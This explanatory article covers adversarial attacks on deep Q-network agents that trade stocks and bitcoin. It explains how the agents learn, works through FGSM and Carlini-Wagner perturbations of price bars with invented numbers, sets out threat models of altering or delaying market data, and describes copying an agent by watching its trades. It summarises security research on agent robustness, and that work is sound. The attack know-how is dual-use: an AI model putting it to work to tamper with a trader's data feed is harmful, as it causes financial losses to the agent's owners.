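# Adversarial attacks on deep Q-network agents that trade stocks and cryptocurrencies

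## How a deep Q-network trades

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action available to a computer program, called an agent, which then takes the action with the highest estimate. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues developed the method in the 2010s and used it to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers have since applied it to trading, where the network takes in recent prices instead of pixels and the actions are to buy, sell or wait.

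A deep Q-network trading agent bases its decisions on the market data it receives. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) tested whether an outsider could change an agent's trades by altering or only delaying that data. They used a simple stock-trading agent and another that manages dollars and bitcoin. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen by an attacker to change the model's output. Here the input is market data and the output is a decision to buy, sell or wait, so a perturbation succeeds when it changes that decision.

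### Trading as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action can affect what comes next. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything that matters for the future.

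In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that trades exchange-traded funds. Its state consists of the latest market data, indicators computed from recent prices, and the position it already holds. The agent can go long (own the asset and gain if it rises), go short (bet on a fall) or close its position, and its reward is the return on its net value after fees. The state includes the position because it changes what an action costs. Going long incurs a commission if the agent has only cash, but not if it already holds the asset.

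The Markov assumption fits markets badly. In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared market states in cryptocurrency futures with returns over the next five minutes and found that nearly identical states led to very different returns. For each state, an agent therefore learns to expect an average of widely varying outcomes.

The agent weights later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step. Faghan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for their stock-trading agent, so a reward sixty steps away counts for about 55 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 250 steps away for about 8 percent. If each step is one minute, rewards in the next hour or two dominate the agent's estimates.

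### How the network learns its estimates

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. With only a few states, one could store the Q-values in a table and correct them until this equation held for every state and action. Market data have too many possible combinations for a table, so a neural network with weights θ takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action.

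A single piece of training data consists of a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From these the DQN method forms a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. It then adjusts θ so as to shrink the squared difference between y and the network's present estimate, Q(s, a; θ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying costs a commission of 0.10, that the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.40, and that γ is 0.99. The target is then −0.10 + 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.30. If the network had put the value of buying at 0.20, the adjustment raises it a little.

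The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network being trained. The program updates this copy only at intervals, such as every 1,000 steps for the stock-trading agent of Faghan and colleagues. Without the copy, every adjustment would also move the target, and the estimates could swing back and forth. Consecutive minutes in a market look much alike, so the agent also uses experience replay. It stores its past steps in a memory and trains on random batches of them, which makes successive training examples less similar.

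Many trading agents use refinements of this scheme. The maximum in the target tends to select estimates that are too high. *RAmmStein* (2026), a paper on automated crypto exchanges, describes double DQN, which uses the current network to pick the action and the target network to supply its value to counter this. *MacroHFT* (Zong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a "dueling" design, which estimates the value of the state and the relative merit of each action separately, then combines the two.

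Price history also allows a shortcut in training. *EarnHFT* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the last second of a recorded price series, computing the best attainable value of every action at every second, and uses these values to guide the network's training. The calculation holds only if the agent's own orders don't affect later prices. Most backtests (trial runs on historical data) make the same assumption, which is reasonable as long as the orders are small.

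During training, the agent occasionally takes a random action to gather experience of choices it currently rates low. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent greedily takes the action with the highest Q-value. Only the ranking of the Q-values affects this choice, so an agent that rates buying at 0.31 and waiting at 0.28 sends the same order as one that rates them at 3 and 0.

### One decision, from ten bars to an order

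The stock-trading agent of Faghan and colleagues receives prices as bars. Each bar summarizes one interval of trading, here a minute, by its first price (the open), its highest, its lowest and its last (the close). The agent receives the ten most recent bars, with each high, low and close expressed as a fractional change from that bar's open. For example, a minute that opened at 200.00, rose to 200.60, dipped to 199.90 and closed at 200.40 becomes 0.0030, −0.0005 and 0.0020. The observation, the full vector the agent receives before it acts, also includes whether it holds a share and the profit or loss on that share so far.

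The network uses the observation to compute a Q-value for each of three actions: buying a share, waiting, and closing the position, which means selling. The agent can own at most one share. Buying when it already owns a share or closing when it owns none has no effect. The agent pays a fixed percentage of the price as commission on each purchase and sale.

For example, suppose an agent holds nothing, pays a commission of 0.1 percent per trade, and has estimates of 0.31 for buying, 0.28 for waiting and 0.27 for closing. It buys, and the reward is −0.1. Some minutes later the price is 0.5 percent higher and closing has the highest estimate, so the agent sells and earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The round trip has made 0.3 percent, but it would have lost money if the price had risen by less than 0.2 percent. Waiting and closing have the same effect when the agent holds nothing, so the difference between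 0.28 and 0.27 is an estimation error. An attacker who replaces one of these two actions with the other changes the output but not the trade, which matters when counting attacks.

### The order book and two indicators

Bars describe completed trades, while the limit order book lists the exchange's unfilled orders by price and size. A limit order offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price, and it stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best offers and moves to the next price when it has used one up. If one coin is for sale at 100, one at 101 and one at 103, a market order to buy three coins costs 304 plus commission, although the best price was 100. Traders call a book deep when it holds large quantities near the best price, so that even big orders move the price little.

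EarnHFT (Qin, Sun and colleagues) and MacroHFT (Zong and colleagues) take in both bars and the order book. Zong and colleagues record five price levels on each side of the book. A common summary of the book is its imbalance, which Qin, Sun and colleagues define as the total size of the sell orders minus that of the buy orders, divided by the sum of both. A value near −1 means buy orders dominate, which traders read as a sign that the price will rise. The imbalance can change without a trade because traders can cancel their orders.

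Many agents also receive indicators, each of which condenses a stretch of bars into one number. The relative strength index (RSI) compares gains with losses. If RS is the average rise over the last n bars (counting falls as zero) divided by the average fall (counting rises as zero), then RSI = 100 − 100/(1 + RS). The RSI is 50 when rises and falls balance and nears 100 when almost every bar is a rise.

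Moving average convergence divergence (MACD) compares a fast and a slow exponential moving average of the price, both of which give recent bars the most weight. The gap between them shows whether the price has lately run above or below its longer trend. Subtracting a short average of that gap, called the signal line, shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Qin, Sun and colleagues call the result of this subtraction MACD, while other authors use that name for the gap itself. The bitcoin agent that Faghan and colleagues attacked reads an MACD with settings of 10, 50 and 5 bars and an RSI over 20 bars. A one-unit change in RSI is not comparable to a one-unit change in MACD, because RSI ranges from 0 to 100 while MACD is in units of the price and has no limits.

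### What "high-frequency" means

In stock markets, high-frequency trading usually refers to trading by firms whose computers react within milliseconds or less. Papers on learning agents use the term far more loosely. EarnHFT can change its position every second, and Qin, Sun and colleagues give an example in which it opens and closes a position within thirty seconds. Zong and colleagues also use the term for MacroHFT, which decides once a minute and made 19 trades in nearly four months of bitcoin data. Qin, Xia and colleagues describe their futures simulator as a high-frequency environment, but their two years of data contain 210,241 steps, or one every five minutes. Faghan and colleagues begin their paper with high-frequency trading, then test their agents on one-minute and hourly data.

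The effect of a given interference depends on these intervals. An observation that arrives one step late is a second old for EarnHFT and an hour old for an agent on hourly data. Ordinary delays also matter more at shorter intervals. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, ran MacroHFT in the paper-trading service of the exchange OKX, which executes orders with simulated money, and measured an average of 5.3 seconds between decision and execution. That is less than a tenth of the interval for an agent that decides once a minute, but an agent that decides every second would have made five more decisions before the first took effect.

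### Stocks and cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrency exchanges never close. A regular session on a US stock exchange lasts six and a half hours, or 390 one-minute bars, and the next session can open at a price far from the last close. An agent that reads a window of recent bars must therefore handle a daily break in stock data but not in crypto data.

Fees differ considerably even among crypto exchanges. Zong and colleagues assume 0.02 percent per trade, following Binance's policy, and Qin, Sun and colleagues charge nothing on one of their four currency pairs. Yu and colleagues apply the OKX rate of 0.10 percent for ordinary purchases and sales. To break even on a purchase and a sale, a trader needs a price move of 0.04 percent when the fee is 0.02 percent, and 0.20 percent when the fee is 0.10 percent. The higher fee may wipe out the profit of a strategy that relies on small price moves.

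A large coin trades on many exchanges at once, each with its own order book and a slightly different price. US shares also trade on many venues, but regulation links these through a consolidated price feed. A crypto agent may take all its data from a single exchange, as the agents of Yu and colleagues did with OKX. The depth of order books varies within the stock and crypto markets at least as much as between them. Bitcoin and the shares of large companies have deep books, while minor coins and the shares of small companies have thin ones, where an order of the same size is filled across more price levels.

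Simulated trading can understate the resulting cost. When Yu and colleagues moved three price predictors and a language model from paper trading to real money, the average difference between intended and executed price grew almost sixfold. None of these methods was a DQN agent, but a DQN agent's orders would be filled from the same order book.

### DQN trading agents in 2025 and 2026

In recent papers the plain DQN serves mainly as a baseline for more elaborate designs. EarnHFT trains hundreds of double-DQN agents with preferences for different market trends, keeps a small fraction of them, and has a router choose one each minute. MacroHFT blends the Q-values of six agents. FineFT, the newest of these systems, trains several DQNs side by side and, when the market no longer resembles its earlier data, switches to a cautious rule that opens no new positions. The three systems come from overlapping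 teams around Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. All three papers report backtests on bitcoin, with these total returns in percent:

| Backtest | Plain DQN | EarnHFT | MacroHFT | FineFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, Sun and colleagues: two bitcoin pairs, nine days each | −3.48 and +0.47 | +0.72 and +0.99 | – | – |
| Zong and colleagues: June to October 2023 | −10.41 | −11.16 | +3.03 | – |
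| Qin, Xia and colleagues: second half of 2023, futures with fivefold leverage | −82.13 | +33.44 | −25.85 | +76.90 |

Each design comes out ahead in the paper that introduces it but may lose money in the next paper's comparison. Periods, fees and leverage differ, so the rows do not contradict one another, but they show that a profit in one period is weak evidence of a profit in another. The plain DQN lost money in all eight markets of the two later papers. This result fits poorly with *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review that counts 62 publications on algorithmic trading and rates DQN algorithms as highly effective for high-frequency trading. However, the baselines may have been at a disadvantage, because Qin, Xia and colleagues gave them the settings of their own method wherever these applied.

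Yu and colleagues, none of whom worked on the three systems, backtested MacroHFT and EarnHFT on 2025 data, giving both the same 52 market features. MacroHFT lost 10.07 percent and EarnHFT 38.57 percent, while holding bitcoin would have lost 7.63 percent. MacroHFT then traded with simulated money from 4 June to 21 September 2026, on prices that nobody could have known when its settings were fixed, and gained 38.12 percent against 30.35 percent for bitcoin. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, in a rising market, of an agent that can only bet on rises. MacroHFT was not among the four methods later tested with real money, none of which did better than holding bitcoin. Because an agent of this type may lose money even without an attack, an experiment has to measure an attack's damage by comparing the attacked agent with the same agent left undisturbed.

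DQN-type agents also make markets and execute large orders. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, train one as a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell, and test it in a simulated order book. It beat a standard formula while order flow was steady, but suffered large falls from its peak value when orders kept coming from one side. A separate agent they trained on shifting flow made money on average. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) studies double-DQN agents that carry out large orders in small pieces. According to *FinRL Contests* (2025), the method remains practical for crypto trading because it suits a short list of discrete actions, and its small networks train quickly on limited data and respond fast.

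It is much harder to establish which models trading firms use. Faghan and colleagues state that TensorTrade, the open-source framework behind their bitcoin agent, is used for live trading on cryptocurrency and stock exchanges, but they name no firms and give no sums or results. *FlowHFT* (2025) describes DQN and double DQN as widely employed for order execution and adaptive trading, but this could refer to research or to commercial trading. Firms have good reason to keep their models private, and Faghan and colleagues note that competition hinders even the benchmarking of such systems' components. Neither source establishes how many firms trade with DQN agents or how much money the agents control.

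## Why a small change in the input can change the trade

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, even when another action's value is almost as high. The Q-values vary smoothly with the input, so as prices change slightly, the values do too, and at some point the value of waiting exceeds that of buying. An attacker wants to find the smallest change to the data that switches the agent's action.

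### The condition for a changed action

Let x be the observation, a the action that the agent chooses and b a rival action. The lead of a over b is

G(x) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b).

If b is the second-best action, G is the action gap. The gradient ∇G lists how steeply G rises or falls with each input feature. If an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the observation, then to first order

G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + ∇G · δ,

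where the dot product multiplies each feature's slope by its change and adds the results.

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. G falls furthest if every feature moves by the full ε against its slope, down where the slope is positive and up where it is negative. The total fall is ε‖∇G‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖∇G‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The agent therefore switches from a to b when

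ε‖∇G‖₁ > G(x).

The threshold for ε is the lead G divided by ‖∇G‖₁, so a small lead or a large gradient makes the trade easier to change. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the threshold, because the lead and the gradient grow by the same factor.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this linear argument to explain why image classifiers fail. Thousands of tiny changes to an image add up to a large change in the output, although no pixel moves by more than ε. This part of the argument applies poorly to trading. A DQN that plays Atari games reads 28,224 pixel values, while the stock-trading agent of Faghan and colleagues reads 32 numbers, and their attacks alter only the three that describe the newest bar. With so few features, a small change can alter the trade only if the Q-values change steeply with those features or the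 best action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the next best.

The following example uses invented numbers. An agent has a lead of G = 0.004, and the slopes for the newest bar's relative high, low and close are ∇G = (−2, 1, −5). The L1 norm is 8, so ε must exceed 0.004/8 = 0.0005. For a share that opened the minute at 200.00, this is ten cents, at which the two actions tie. An attacker who moves each price by eleven cents, raising the high and the close and lowering the low, changes the order:

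| | Open | High | Low | Close | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bar | 200.00 | 200.60 | 199.90 | 200.40 | 0.0040 |
| Altered bar | 200.00 | 200.71 | 199.79 | 200.51 | −0.0004 |

Faghan and colleagues require each altered bar to be one that could have occurred, so its high may not be below its open, its low may not be above its open, and its close must lie between the high and low. These rules sometimes prevent the attacker from making the full change. For example, if a bar closed at its high, the attacker could not lower the high and raise the close, even if the slopes favored doing so, and would have to make a weaker change. In their attacks on the stock agent, ε ranges from 0.0001 to 0.001, which is two to twenty cents on a price of $200.

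### FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full step in every feature:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

J is a loss that rises as the network's output favors the current action less strongly. It can be computed directly from a classifier's output probabilities, but a DQN outputs Q-values. The DQN's selected action can't supply the loss either, because almost every tiny change in the input leaves it the same, so its gradient is zero. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum. J is then the negative logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Only the attacker uses these probabilities, and the agent still acts on its Q-values.

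With two actions, FGSM gives exactly the step derived above, because J rises whenever G falls. With more than two, it moves the input towards all the rival actions at once, weighting each by its probability. For Q-values of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.27, the two rivals each have a probability of about 33 percent, so FGSM pushes towards both almost equally, even if one would be much easier to reach. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one rival, computes the loss for that action and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

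FGSM is cheap but doesn't look for the smallest sufficient change, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out. Their own attack searches for the δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The target action is t, and Z stands for the network's outputs before the softmax, which in a DQN are the Q-values. The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The second is positive as long as some other action has a higher Q-value than the target, and κ sets the margin by which the target's Q-value should exceed the others. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest constant c that works, because too small a value never changes the decision and too large a value changes the input more than necessary. Their search takes 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. They also write the altered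 input as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. In an untargeted attack on a DQN, the natural choice for f is the action gap.

In the invented example, FGSM has to move each of the three prices by just over ten cents to change the trade. The shortest perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner measure length, is proportional to the slopes: about five cents on the high, three on the low and thirteen on the close. It is shorter overall than the FGSM perturbation but changes the close by more. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of FGSM that limits the sum of all changes and concentrates them on the features with the steepest slopes. Here it would add just over sixteen cents to the close and leave the other two prices unchanged. Which of the three perturbations is smallest depends on how size is measured.

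A Carlini-Wagner search can also return a change much larger than the smallest one that would work. Faghan and colleagues limited the search to 100 steps with a high learning rate to save computation. In one of their successful examples, the relative high and close both drop from 0.0071 to 0.0002, a change almost seven times as large as the maximum they allowed FGSM.

The flip condition depends on G being roughly linear between the true and the altered input, and the evidence on this comes from image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 images from each of two collections and tracked the target's output along the straight path from each image to its adversarial version. They found a correlation with a straight line above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the FGSM direction crossed significantly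 more pieces than a random direction did. The paper takes this as a refutation of the linear explanation. Both findings can be right, since a path of many short pieces with similar slopes is still nearly straight. An attacker can use the condition to estimate ε but has to run the network on the altered input to confirm the estimate.

### The same bar from noise, the market or an attacker

Data errors can also change a decision, but their direction is random. If errors moved each of the three prices in the example by eleven cents, up or down with equal probability, only one of the eight combinations would change the action. The other seven would either raise G or lower it too little.

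The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of features. If all slopes are equally steep, the worst perturbation of n features moves G about √n times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same size. This factor is 168 for the Atari screen but only 1.7 for three features. With so few features, random errors in a single bar could have a fair part of an attack's effect, so an experiment needs a control with random changes of equal size to distinguish the two. Faghan and colleagues report no such control.

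Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial perturbations, at least in image classification. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and FGSM still fooled it 86 to 90 percent of the time, about as often as it fooled a classifier trained without noise. For a classifier trained on FGSM examples, the rate was 17.9 percent.

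A real market could also produce the altered bar in the table. If the share had really closed at 200.51, the agent would receive the same observation and send the same order, which might well be the right response. Under attack, the share is still at 200.40, so the order goes through near that price, and the agent's profit depends on the true market even though it chose the trade using false data.

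Much financial research labelled "adversarial" concerns changes in the market. Xia and colleagues train their agent against an adversary that changes the macroeconomic conditions behind simulated prices. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary sets price drift, liquidity and depth. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) tests agents that hedge options on five US stocks, in simulations that reflect the stocks' behavior in different periods. Adversarial training reduced risk by amounts that varied from stock to stock. All these agents receive accurate data about a difficult market, so the results don't carry over to agents that receive a false bar. Faghan and colleagues expect existing risk-aware methods to help little against attackers, because those methods deal with accidental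 noise.

### Narrow gaps between Q-values

Price changes over a minute are mostly noise, so the Q-values of buying and waiting may be close together. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) argue that a wide gap between the values of actions protects an agent's choice from errors in its estimates. They add that a wide gap may be crucial for systems that act at short intervals, including real-time markets.

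The gap between Q-values shrinks as the interval between decisions gets shorter. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier mathematical result that differences between Q-values are proportional to this interval when it is short. A bad choice does less harm if it lasts one second instead of one minute. A gap of 0.06 for an agent that decides every minute would become about 0.001 for one that decides every second.

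That alone doesn't make the agent easier to attack. If all differences between Q-values shrink in proportion to h, so do their slopes, and the threshold G/‖∇G‖₁ stays the same. The risk comes from the network's estimation errors, which don't necessarily shrink. If the true gap is 0.001 and the errors vary by 0.01 between similar observations, the errors determine how the actions rank, and a small change in the input can reverse that ranking. Wiltzer and colleagues cite experiments in which deep Q-learning agents performed inconsistently and often poorly at short intervals. These results fit the explanation, but the experiments included no attacker.

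Commissions also affect the gap between the values of waiting and buying. Suppose the stock agent pays a commission of 0.1 percent, holds nothing and expects no price change. Buying would cost it two commissions by the time it sold again, so it values waiting about 0.2 more than buying, which is fifty times the gap in the invented example. The gap is narrow when the agent expects a rise that makes buying worthwhile. Waiting then only postpones the purchase by a minute, and the gap is roughly the rise expected in that minute. By this reasoning, an agent is most vulnerable around the moments when it trades, and noisy prices alone may even keep it safely inactive.

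*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) observes that a small gap between Q-values makes a wrong choice more likely but the resulting loss smaller. This smaller loss applies to a single mistake, because a Q-value measures the expected return if the agent chooses well from the next step on. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can repeatedly eat a cake, which brings an immediate reward and a risk of lasting harm. If eating once reduces the agent's expected return by a small amount, eating at every opportunity reduces it by nearly twice as much. An attacker who strikes every minute causes repeated mistakes, and the total loss can exceed what the gap suggests.

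This explanation remains unconfirmed for trading agents under attack. Faghan and colleagues publish no Q-values for their two agents, so readers cannot check whether the attacks succeeded mainly where the gaps between Q-values were narrow. Some training methods enforce a wider gap as a defense.

### A false bar in the history window

A false bar enters the stock agent's ten-bar window as the newest bar and moves back one position each minute, so it is an input to ten decisions before it drops out. The attacker chose it to change the first decision. Its effect on the other nine is largely random because the slopes differ between positions in the window.

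Faghan and colleagues measured how often an altered input also changed later actions of their bitcoin agent, which reads the last 20 hours of market data. After a successful untargeted attack they left the altered values in the window, and after a failed one they restored the originals. If an earlier alteration had already changed the agent's action at a later hour, they counted that hour and didn't attack it. They counted between 0 and 7 such hours in each run of about 250 hours. Over all six runs, 23 successful attacks led to 22 further changed actions. A change in the agent's holdings cannot explain these later actions, because its observation contains only market data. The figures come from one trained agent on one stretch of prices, and there is no such count for the stock agent.

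They also argue that the bars from failed attacks would affect later decisions if they stayed in the window, but they did not test this. An attacker with a copy of the network can test an alteration before sending it, and so has no reason to send bars that fail. Without a copy, the attacker has to send the false bar without knowing whether it will work.

How long a false bar affects the agent also depends on the trading software. If the program downloads the whole window again each minute, the next download restores the correct values unless the attacker alters them again. If it computes indicators from stored prices, the error may remain after the false bar has left the window, because an exponential moving average never drops an old price completely.

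### A wrong trade and the states after it

The stock agent's input also includes its own position and profit, so a wrong trade changes its next input even if all later market data are correct.

Sometimes the agent recovers easily. If an attack makes it wait instead of buying, it can buy a minute later and miss only that minute's price change. But if an attack makes it buy a share when it would have waited, it can either sell at once, having paid two commissions it cannot recover, or keep the share and be exposed to price changes it would otherwise have avoided.

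Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that when an attack forces an agent to change its action, the agent may respond with other actions that work nearly as well. They attacked a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without running into hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over all its inputs made the robot stray a little, but it still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same total perturbation on the inputs that described what lay ahead, the robot hit hazards and never reached the goal.

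Errors have less opportunity to build up in a trading backtest than in a task like robot navigation. A robot that turns the wrong way ends up in different surroundings. In a backtest, the prices continue as recorded whatever the agent does, so a wrong trade changes only the account. The bitcoin agent doesn't observe its account, so after a wrong order it receives the same market data and sends the same orders as it would have otherwise. But because each order's size is a fraction of the agent's balance, the amounts it buys or sells are different.

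It is plausible that one wrong trade leads to others, but this has not been measured for trading agents. A direct test would change a single action, leave all later data untouched and compare the agent's later trades with and without the change. Faghan and colleagues instead varied how often they attacked and recorded accumulated reward, which mixes the immediate loss with the effects of the window and the position.

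Research on other tasks suggests that attackers benefit somewhat from planning ahead. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticize FGSM-type attacks for considering only the current step. They trained a network to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones and the agent's future reward, and tested it on Atari games, simulated robot control and football. Their method is considerably more complicated, and it outperformed earlier attacks that also considered future reward by a modest 3 percent or so.

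### Agents other than deep Q-networks

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to attack agents trained on four Atari games with DQN and with two other methods, TRPO and A3C, which train a network to output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 at least halved the score, even though a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. All three methods were vulnerable, but DQN agents' scores fell more, especially in three of the games. This comparison rests on at most three trained agents per game and method. DQN agents may be more vulnerable because they switch actions abruptly when another action's Q-value becomes the highest, whereas an agent that draws its action from probabilities changes its behavior gradually, but the experiments don't isolate this factor.

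A small change in the input can abruptly change the behavior even of agents that sample their actions at random. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) mapped which action such a game-playing agent took most often for images around a given one. They found that small steps in the FGSM direction could change that action drastically.

Newer studies extend the finding to agents with continuous actions, such as the force of a motor or, in trading, the size of a position. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks a simulated running robot that uses one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value. The attacker follows the gradient back through both networks to the observation and looks for the change that most reduces the expected return. Every change in the input shifts the action a little, so the attacker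 doesn't need to make a second-best action score higher than the best one.

A trading firm would not escape adversarial attacks by replacing its DQN with another learning method. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks published since 2021 on the observations, actions, rewards and models of agents with and without Q-values. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes from its review that attackers have consistently degraded the performance of learning agents. Even very simple models are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues made a single-layer classifier misread 99.9 percent of handwritten digits, though the perturbation was large enough to see. It is unknown whether a DQN is more exposed than the alternatives in trading, since none of these comparisons involved a trading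 agent.

The similarity between agents also helps attackers who cannot inspect their target. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another that had learned the same game. The attack was weaker when the second agent had a different random start, and weaker still when it was trained with a different method, but it still reduced the score significantly in most games. When He and colleagues have no access to the target, they use the same idea, training a substitute and developing the attack on it. An attacker could train a substitute for a trading agent on public price histories, but would have to guess the target's input features, window length and reward.

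## Who could alter what the agent sees

To change a trade, an attacker needs access to the agent's data and enough knowledge of the agent to choose a useful alteration. Faghan and colleagues set out both in a threat model for trained agents, which lists the parts of a system an attacker could reach and what the attacker might know.

### The observation, reward and actuator channels

The agent receives market data through the observation channel. The trading program builds the observation from exchange data, market indicators and social-media indicators. The agent receives information about its gains and losses through the reward channel and sends orders to the market through the actuator channel.

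Faghan and colleagues propose two attacks on the observation channel. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between the data source and the agent intercepts an observation and passes on an altered one. In a denial-of-service attack, someone overloads a system so that it responds late or not at all, leaving the agent to act on old data. They consider the reward channel harder to reach because it often depends on the trader's own bank account or portfolio. An attacker can still damage these accounts indirectly by making the agent trade badly.

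False rewards would also achieve little against a DQN agent with fixed weights, because it no longer uses rewards to choose its trades. They would matter if the owner kept retraining the agent on recent results, which Faghan and colleagues describe as a feature of such trading systems. An attacker who controlled the actuator channel could replace the agent's orders without having to deceive it.

An attacker who wants to alter a price has to read and rewrite the message, which properly applied encryption prevents. Delaying a price is possible even with encryption, because an attacker who controls part of the network only has to hold the message back. Overloading a server gives much less control over the delay, because the server may slow down by an unpredictable amount or stop altogether, whereas Faghan and colleagues test a delay of exactly one step.

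### What the attacker knows about the agent

A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights, and so can compute the gradients that FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack need. Faghan and colleagues assume the attacker has this knowledge in all their experiments. Someone who has broken into the computer that runs the agent may be able to copy the whole model, but someone who only intercepts its data can't. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals.

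*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the agent's source code, network design, weights or training method, but does know the state of the market and the action the agent chooses in it. Ataiefard and Hemmati state that many trading platforms make these actions public.

An attacker probably couldn't identify the agent's trades on most exchanges, which publish trades without the traders' names. *Are You Trading Stocks Securely* (Hernandez, 2018), a security study of trading apps, reports that some brokers offer social feeds where users share their orders, but a firm with a profitable agent has little reason to use them. The attacker in Ataiefard and Hemmati's simulation also receives information that a public feed wouldn't show. Its training reward depends partly on how far it shifts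 the probability that the agent assigns to its chosen action, and an order doesn't reveal this probability.

### Copying an agent by watching it

An attacker who can watch an agent for long enough may be able to train a copy of it and use the copy to prepare attacks. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) tested this on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

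Their attacker records the state, action, reward and next state at each step and trains a Q-network on these records. The training combines the usual DQN error with a term that rewards imitation:

J = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a*).

Here a* is the action the target agent took, and ℓ(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term is zero only when the copy's Q-value for the target's action is at least 0.8 higher than its Q-value for any other action. The attacker then continues training the copy in their own version of the task.

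Behzadan and Hsu copied a DQN agent and two agents trained with A2C and PPO2, methods that output action probabilities. They computed FGSM perturbations on each copy and applied those that changed the copy's action to the original agent. The table gives the average number of steps, in an episode of 500, at which the original changed its action too:

| Steps observed | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
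| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

After 5,000 observed steps, the attack changed the DQN agent's action about a third of the time. After 1,000 it almost never did.

In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copy's Q-values to train an attacker to choose when to attack. Seven to eleven attacks per episode eliminated nearly all of the DQN agent's score, even when the copy came from only 1,000 steps. But they assumed that every attack forced the action the attacker wanted, so the experiment tested the timing of attacks, not whether the perturbations work. Mistakes also do more damage in CartPole, where the episode ends when the pole falls, than in trading, where an agent usually survives a few bad trades.

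For an agent that decides once a minute, 5,000 steps take about 13 sessions on a US stock exchange or three and a half days on a crypto exchange. An agent that decides once an hour would take almost seven months on a crypto exchange. The attacker would also need much of what Behzadan and Hsu provided: the full state, the exact reward and a copy of the environment. Public price histories can replace only the copy of the environment.

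Agents that seldom trade are particularly hard to copy. MacroHFT traded so rarely in its backtest that an attacker could learn little about when it buys from a record of its choices. The attacker would also need to know that the agent was running during the minutes when it sent no order.

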